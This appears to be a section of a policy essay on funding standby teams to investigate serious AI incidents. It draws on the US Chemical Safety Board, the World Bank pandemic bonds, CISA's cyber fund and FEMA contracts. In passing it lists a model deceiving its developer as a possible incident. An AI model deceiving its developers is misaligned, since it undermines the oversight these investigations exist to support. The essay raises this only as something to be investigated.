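Rarer disasters could justify the cost by themselves. Suppose an AI incident causes $10 billion in damage, as much as NotPetya, once every 100 years on average. The expected loss is then $100 million a year, and readiness would cover its fixed costs if it reduced that loss by 10.5%. If such an incident happened once every 20 years, a 2.1% reduction would be enough. Nobody has good evidence for either frequency, or for how much a standby team would reduce the damage. A funder could therefore reasonably start with three teams and shared computers, and add more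 if the drills and first call-outs went well.

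## What happens when the funding decision is put off

A funder that starts with three teams can build on that decision. Putting the decision off is riskier, though it can look like progress from outside. Even if legislators create an investigating body or a bank announces an emergency fund, there may still be nobody ready to work on the day of an incident.

### Three forms of deferral

| Form | What exists on the day of an incident | What somebody still has to do | Example |
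|---|---|---|---|
| No decision | Whatever companies and agencies happen to have | Choose a host, raise money, vet a team and agree terms | Frontier AI incidents in 2026 |
| A body created in law without money | A legal mandate | Obtain funds, hire staff and write procedures | US Chemical Safety Board, 1990–1998 |
| Money that waits for a declaration or trigger | A fund and rules for spending it | Establish that the conditions are met, then find a team if none is under contract | World Bank pandemic facility, CISA's cyber fund |

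The lack of a scheme is easy to notice, but an unfunded body or a locked fund can reduce the pressure to do more, because legislators can cite it as evidence that they have acted.

### A safety board without a budget

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate serious chemical accidents, modelling it on the NTSB, the transport accident investigator. The Board did not open until January 1998. *Chemical Safety Board* (Wood, 1999), a statement to the Senate from GAO, Congress's audit agency, attributed the delay to a shortage of funds. According to *America's Industrial Accident Investigators* (Johnson, 2017), Congress and two presidents had refused to pay for the Board.

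In April 1995 an explosion at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. With no Board to investigate, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, formed a joint team. EPA (1997) announced its report in October 1997, two and a half years after the explosion.

Other investigations ran into legal limits. The Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* reports that a California refinery kept EPA officials out after a fatal explosion in January 1997. That May, OSHA declined to investigate an explosion at the Hanford nuclear weapons site because it lacked authority there. The Fund, an environmental group, welcomed the Board, but its examples show why existing agencies could not fully substitute for it.

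As a rough estimate, the Board would have carried out about 40 more investigations if it had not existed only in law for those years. This assumes the pace at which it first worked, when it started only five or six full investigations a year. The number of fatal incidents in that period was much higher, at about 900, based on Board figures that Wood reported, which show an average of 127 chemical incidents a year causing deaths between 1987 and 1996. Those data are poor, and some of the incidents were transport accidents that the NTSB could investigate.

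The Napp explosion eventually created enough pressure for Congress to provide $4 million, but the funding didn't make the Board fully operational at once. Two days after it opened, an explosion at a Nevada factory killed four people, so the staff had to start their first case before they had finished setting up. They had expected to complete investigations within six months, but the first two took nine and eleven. By March 1999 the Board had nine more unfinished and had stopped opening new ones.

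GAO's *Chemical Safety Board* (2000) found that 10 of the 18 posts the Board had planned for investigations and safety were still vacant in June 2000. Recruiting took six months or longer, partly because experts in the oil and chemical industries earned high salaries and did not want to move to Washington. An AI body that recruits well-paid laboratory staff should expect similar trouble. The Board had also signed most of its larger contracts before writing procedures for awarding them, and its investigation rules did not yet cover conflicts of interest.

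Congress can also stop funding a body it has already set up. The University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations* says the Board reportedly would not investigate an October 2025 refinery explosion in California, because of the government shutdown and a lack of funding.

In May 2026 a tank implosion at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. Investigators had barely started when a House committee took up a proposal to cut the Chemical Safety Board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The White House wanted to abolish the Board. The committee then approved $14 million, as KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported. The disaster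 may have helped the Board keep its funding, as earlier ones did, though the timing alone can't prove it.

### Pandemic insurance that paid after four months

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because money had been slow to reach West Africa during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Bonds provided part of the Facility's insurance. Investors earned interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they lost part of their money and the poorest countries received it.

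The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for its pandemic bonds to pay out for a coronavirus. They included at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in the countries the Bank lends to, and 20 deaths in each of at least two countries. Cases also had to be growing exponentially, and at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began. The table counts from 31 December 2019, the start date given in Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*.

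| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | World Bank announces up to $14 billion of other emergency support | 63 |
| 24 March | Twelve-week waiting period ends | 84 |
| 31 March | Outbreak first meets the growth condition | 91 |
| 17 April | Independent calculation agent confirms that all conditions are met | 108 |
| 27 April | The Facility's steering body allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
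| 30 September | All the money has been transferred | 274 |

The Bank's other emergency programme, announced on 3 March, needed no such calculation. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) reports that the Bank approved its first set of projects on 2 April, while confirmation for the insurance was still pending.

The waiting period and the calculations account for less than half of the 274 days. The transfers took up to 156 days after the steering body divided up the money. A simpler trigger would therefore not have been enough without equally fast payment arrangements.

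The Facility did pay out more than the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums. The poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, so for them the money came earlier in the outbreak than one would assume from the date. But the Facility could not pay for preparation, so a country that wanted to train staff before its first case had to find the money elsewhere.

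The Facility also had a cash window, from which the steering body could release money at its discretion. In 2019 it sent $50 million to fight an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and transfers took only days once approved. The insurance paid nothing for that outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people, because nearly all the deaths were in one country. An AI fund that waited for a calculated amount of damage could likewise pay nothing for a serious incident that stayed inside one developer.

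### CISA's fund and the declaration nobody seems to have made

In November 2021 Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund for CISA and provided $20 million a year for five years. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security can make the Fund available for a response by declaring a significant incident. The incident must have happened or be about to happen, and must be likely to cause demonstrable harm, for example to national security, the economy or public confidence. The Secretary must also find that other available resources are probably insufficient.

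Only the Secretary may make the declaration, which lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. It requires showing that existing resources are insufficient, which would be hard in the first hours of an AI incident. Officials would need some idea of the incident's size, and investigators might be the people best able to tell them.

The law also lets the Secretary avoid this delay by using the Fund to sign standby contracts with private incident responders before any declaration. CISA could then have teams under contract when the Secretary makes the declaration. This is close to a retainer scheme for ordinary cyber incidents.

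The government seems to have made little use of this power. The White House budget office releases the money through yearly schedules, which the website OpenOMB publishes. Under the first schedule, CISA was to deliver a final plan for running the Fund by 31 March 2022. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022) shows that in November 2022 the budget office still made the second year's money conditional on a final plan. All $19.95 million of that year's money was carried forward unspent on 30 September 2025, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025).

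This record covers only one year's money, and CISA may have spent some of the money from other years. But the law requires the Secretary to publish any declaration within 72 hours, and none appears to be on record. The Fund may not have been needed, since other budgets can pay for a response. Even so, that $19.95 million had paid for no standby contracts almost three years after the budget office first scheduled it.

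The unspent money would cover the fixed costs of the AI scheme proposed earlier, $10.5 million a year, for nearly two years. Congress would probably have to broaden the law first, because the Fund pays for cyber work such as malware analysis and for contracts tied to a possible declaration. An AI incident without a break-in might not qualify.

Separate money for emergencies doesn't guarantee enough staff to use it. Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, warned Congress that a lapse in DHS funding would strain operations and delay cyber response.

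### Why waiting is attractive

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha's general explanation is that the ability to respond is a public good. Many people benefit from it, but a few have to pay for it or accept limits on their business.

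Suppose each of five developers would gain $3 million a year from a scheme with fixed costs of $10.5 million. Together they would gain $15 million, so the scheme is worthwhile, but none would pay for it alone. Each can also hope that the other four will pay while it still gets most of the benefit. Future victims outside the industry would gain too, but they don't know in advance who they are, so they can't easily pool their money.

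Committing to a response in advance has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Mengesha points out that companies keep bargaining power by leaving their plans vague. A developer that has promised to admit investigators after a defined event has less room to negotiate when that event happens. Regulators may also prefer not to commit to a response that could later look excessive.

Disagreement about thresholds makes this worse. Mengesha cites an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even though they all preferred the cooperative outcome. A laboratory game can't show how OpenAI or Congress will behave, but the problem is similar. A developer that doesn't know how serious an incident must be before others act has little reason to pay for its part of a joint response.

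Funding is harder to renew after a year without serious incidents. If incidents occur independently and average one a year, there is a 37% chance of none in a given year. At the rate of six a year assumed earlier, a year with none is very unlikely. The scheme would therefore look most wasteful if incidents became rarer, perhaps because developers had improved their controls. Mengesha adds that warning systems decay into occasional check-ins without steady investment, which makes the next budget even harder to defend.

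### Whether filed plans and bonds would bind anyone

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would list plans rather than investigators and compute providers. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file standardised plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, test them in exercises and look for gaps.

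Organisations with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. They could also post a bond, which they would forfeit if a trigger they had declared occurred and they failed to act.

Filing response plans with an authority would make one kind of deferral harder to hide. If six organisations planned to rely on outside forensic investigators but none had reserved any, the authority could see the gap before an incident. Mengesha thinks that transparency alone might improve coordination substantially, and that a basic version of the scheme needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises.

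Whether the bonds would bind anyone depends on details that Mengesha leaves open, especially their size and who decides that a trigger has occurred. Consider a developer that would lose $50 million by delaying a product while investigators worked. If the authority could prove a broken promise in only one case out of four, the bond would have to exceed $200 million to make keeping the promise cheaper:

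$50 million / 0.25 = $200 million

If the bond were smaller than the cost of meeting the obligation, the developer could forfeit it and refuse. The developer would also know most about whether the trigger had occurred, and could weaken its obligation by writing a vague trigger. A bond does even less to bind a government agency, because the agency would forfeit public money.

Bonds would work better for narrow duties that outsiders can check, such as preserving a list of records or giving a team access to a named system within 24 hours. The host body could write these duties itself and let an independent referee decide whether the developer had complied. A bond would also strengthen the call-out agreement, because the host could collect it without first proving how much damage the developer's refusal had caused. None of this would bind a developer that never posted a bond, unless a law required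 one.

Mengesha anticipates part of this problem, warning that organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Mengesha responds to the lack of enforcement by arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. That seems right for sharing plans and running exercises, which are cheap, but less convincing for large bonds, because a badly written trigger could penalise a developer for a sensible decision and discourage others from joining.

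### What a late start does to an investigation

If nobody has prepared, the first thing lost is evidence, since logs at an affected company may expire while others argue about who should pay. The negotiations also change. Before an incident, a developer doesn't know which clause will matter most, so it has some reason to accept terms that would be fair in most cases. Afterwards, it may know which questions would embarrass it. It also holds the records and loses less from each day of delay than investigators do.

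The investigators may therefore accept a narrow scope to get access. OpenAI excluded its own safeguards from METR's inquiry, which is consistent with this, but it's impossible to tell from METR's public account how much the lack of terms agreed in advance contributed. In a rush, the parties may also sign a contract that nobody has checked properly, especially its terms on publication and liability.

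Some of the best specialists may already be working for somebody else. A developer's lawyers can hire forensic firms within hours of learning about an incident, which gives those firms a conflict of interest if a victim or regulator later asks for their help. Even a developer that only wants good advice can hire much of a small pool of specialists.

Security clearances can take longer than all of this. Full US top-secret clearances have often taken six months or more in recent years. Temporary clearances are quicker, but they may not cover everything an investigator needs to see. An otherwise ideal team could be barred from working on incidents that involve classified systems or a model's knowledge of weapons until the investigation was nearly over.

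While these delays affect one incident, building the whole scheme late affects every incident until it is ready. Suppose the scheme takes nine months to build: two to set up the host body, four to vet teams and negotiate with developers, two to prepare the computers, and one for drills. If the funding decision is made on the day of the first incident, the scheme will not be ready for that incident or for any in the next nine months.

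| Serious incidents a year, on average | Further incidents in nine months, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 99% |

If incidents come in clusters, more of them will fall in the months just after the first.

Funders rarely decide immediately. US federal agencies are running on temporary funding until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (National Law Review, 2026), and such funding usually excludes new programmes. If Congress funded a scheme on that date and construction took nine months, the scheme would be ready in September 2027, 14 months after the attack on Hugging Face. At a rate of six serious incidents a year, about seven more would occur in those 14 months.

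A small non-profit with willing developers might take less than nine months, but a new federal agency seems likely to take longer, given that the Chemical Safety Board still had vacancies two and a half years after it opened.

### What changed after Hurricane Katrina

FEMA, the US disaster agency, had too few contracts ready when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. It awarded four large contracts for temporary housing with little competition. The Government Accountability Office later told Congress that poor planning had led to waste, including $3 million for 4,000 beds that nobody used and $10 million to renovate 240 rooms that housed only six people.

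In 2006 Congress required FEMA to arrange contracts in advance for goods and services that disasters regularly require. Suppliers agree to terms beforehand, and FEMA places orders as needed. GAO reported in December 2018 that FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers had committed about $4.5 billion through these contracts in response to hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires, which all came within a few months in 2017.

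FEMA still had to buy some supplies in a hurry, and after Hurricane Maria it gave a new company with little experience contracts worth about $30 million for tarpaulins and plastic sheeting. The company delivered nothing. FEMA cancelled the contracts without paying, but people in Puerto Rico with damaged roofs had lost weeks.

GAO also found that FEMA's strategy for advance contracts was out of date and that its guidance did not make clear when staff should use them. FEMA had sometimes planned replacements so late that it had to extend old contracts, and it had not given state and local officials enough information about what was available. After signing contracts early, somebody still has to renew them and make sure the people in charge know they exist.

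FEMA offers better evidence for advance contracts than the pandemic facility or CISA's fund, because it has used its contracts on a large scale. But FEMA can predict much of what a hurricane victim will need. An order for an AI investigation is harder to write in advance, because no one knows yet whether the model will have attacked a server, deceived its developer or helped someone with a weapon.

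### The case for waiting

This uncertainty is a good reason not to build everything at once. A team assembled in early 2025 might have been good at testing how a single model answered dangerous questions, but poorly equipped to work out how some 1,200 agents cooperated through a software store. A law that fixed the required qualifications then could have kept the wrong people on the registry for years.

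A new body may also duplicate existing work. The White House argues this about the Chemical Safety Board, saying that EPA has more than adequate capabilities. For AI, METR and the developers' own teams have already produced useful investigations, so a standby scheme would deserve credit only for what it added. Teams also lose practice if they go too long between incidents, although drills can slow the decline.

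Waiting is therefore worth something, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much. On the earlier budget, with 5.4 serious incidents a year, the break-even loss is $1.9 million per incident. Suppose a scheme built now has a 30% chance of needing a $5 million redesign, and waiting one year would avoid it. The expected saving is $1.5 million, which raises the break-even loss for that year only slightly:

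($10.5 million + $1.5 million) / 5.4 = $2.2 million

If readiness prevents much more than that, waiting is a mistake even with a serious risk of choosing the wrong design. If it prevents much less, the full scheme is a poor investment even with the right design. The risk of a bad design changes the decision only when readiness prevents close to that amount, unless a redesign would cost far more than $5 million.

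Waiting is also worthwhile only if the funder learns something in the meantime. The Chemical Safety Board opened after a delay of more than seven years and still had no contracting procedures or rules on conflicts of interest. In AI, much of the useful information will come from investigating incidents, and a funder that pays for no investigations depends on which ones developers allow and what they publish.

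### Committing in stages

A funder can keep much of the flexibility of waiting by starting with the items that take a long time to arrange and cost little to change. The table uses the prices from the earlier budget. The estimate for the first stage assumes three staff at $250,000 each and $500,000 for vetting and lawyers.

| Stage | What it pays for | Fixed yearly cost | What would still be missing |
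|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | A vetted list, standard call-out agreements and a small staff | $1.3 million | Teams that have to come, reserved computers |
| Core | Three teams on retainer, one triage pair, one cluster, full host staff and drills | $6.7 million | Cover for many overlaps and conflicts of interest |
| Full scheme | Six teams, two triage pairs and two clusters | $10.5 million | Cover for an unusually large group of incidents |

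The first stage limits later choices very little. Changing a standard agreement or adding a biologist to a list costs little, and both could save time even if the later stages never happen. The first stage could begin with two or three willing developers. Mengesha similarly recommends starting with small groups whose procedures can fit together later, because a global agreement is unlikely to come in time.

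The core stage should use short contracts. Retainers might last two years, with the required skills reviewed every year, so that a mistake about the mix of specialists can be corrected. The host could rent computers on similar terms, which would cost somewhat more but avoid leaving it with a cluster that no longer fits the newest models.

The host should also have a small fund that its director can spend immediately, like the pandemic facility's cash window. One million dollars would pay for about one full investigation. Spending from a larger reserve could require a board vote, provided that members had to vote within a day and the first team could start work in the meantime.

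A staged plan can easily stop at its cheapest stage. To prevent this, the funder could commit the money for the core stage at the start and release it automatically after a year, unless the board publishes its reasons for stopping. The release could come sooner if two incidents overlapped and no team was available. Legislators may dislike spending that grows by default, so the plan should have a fixed spending limit and end after perhaps four years unless they renew it.
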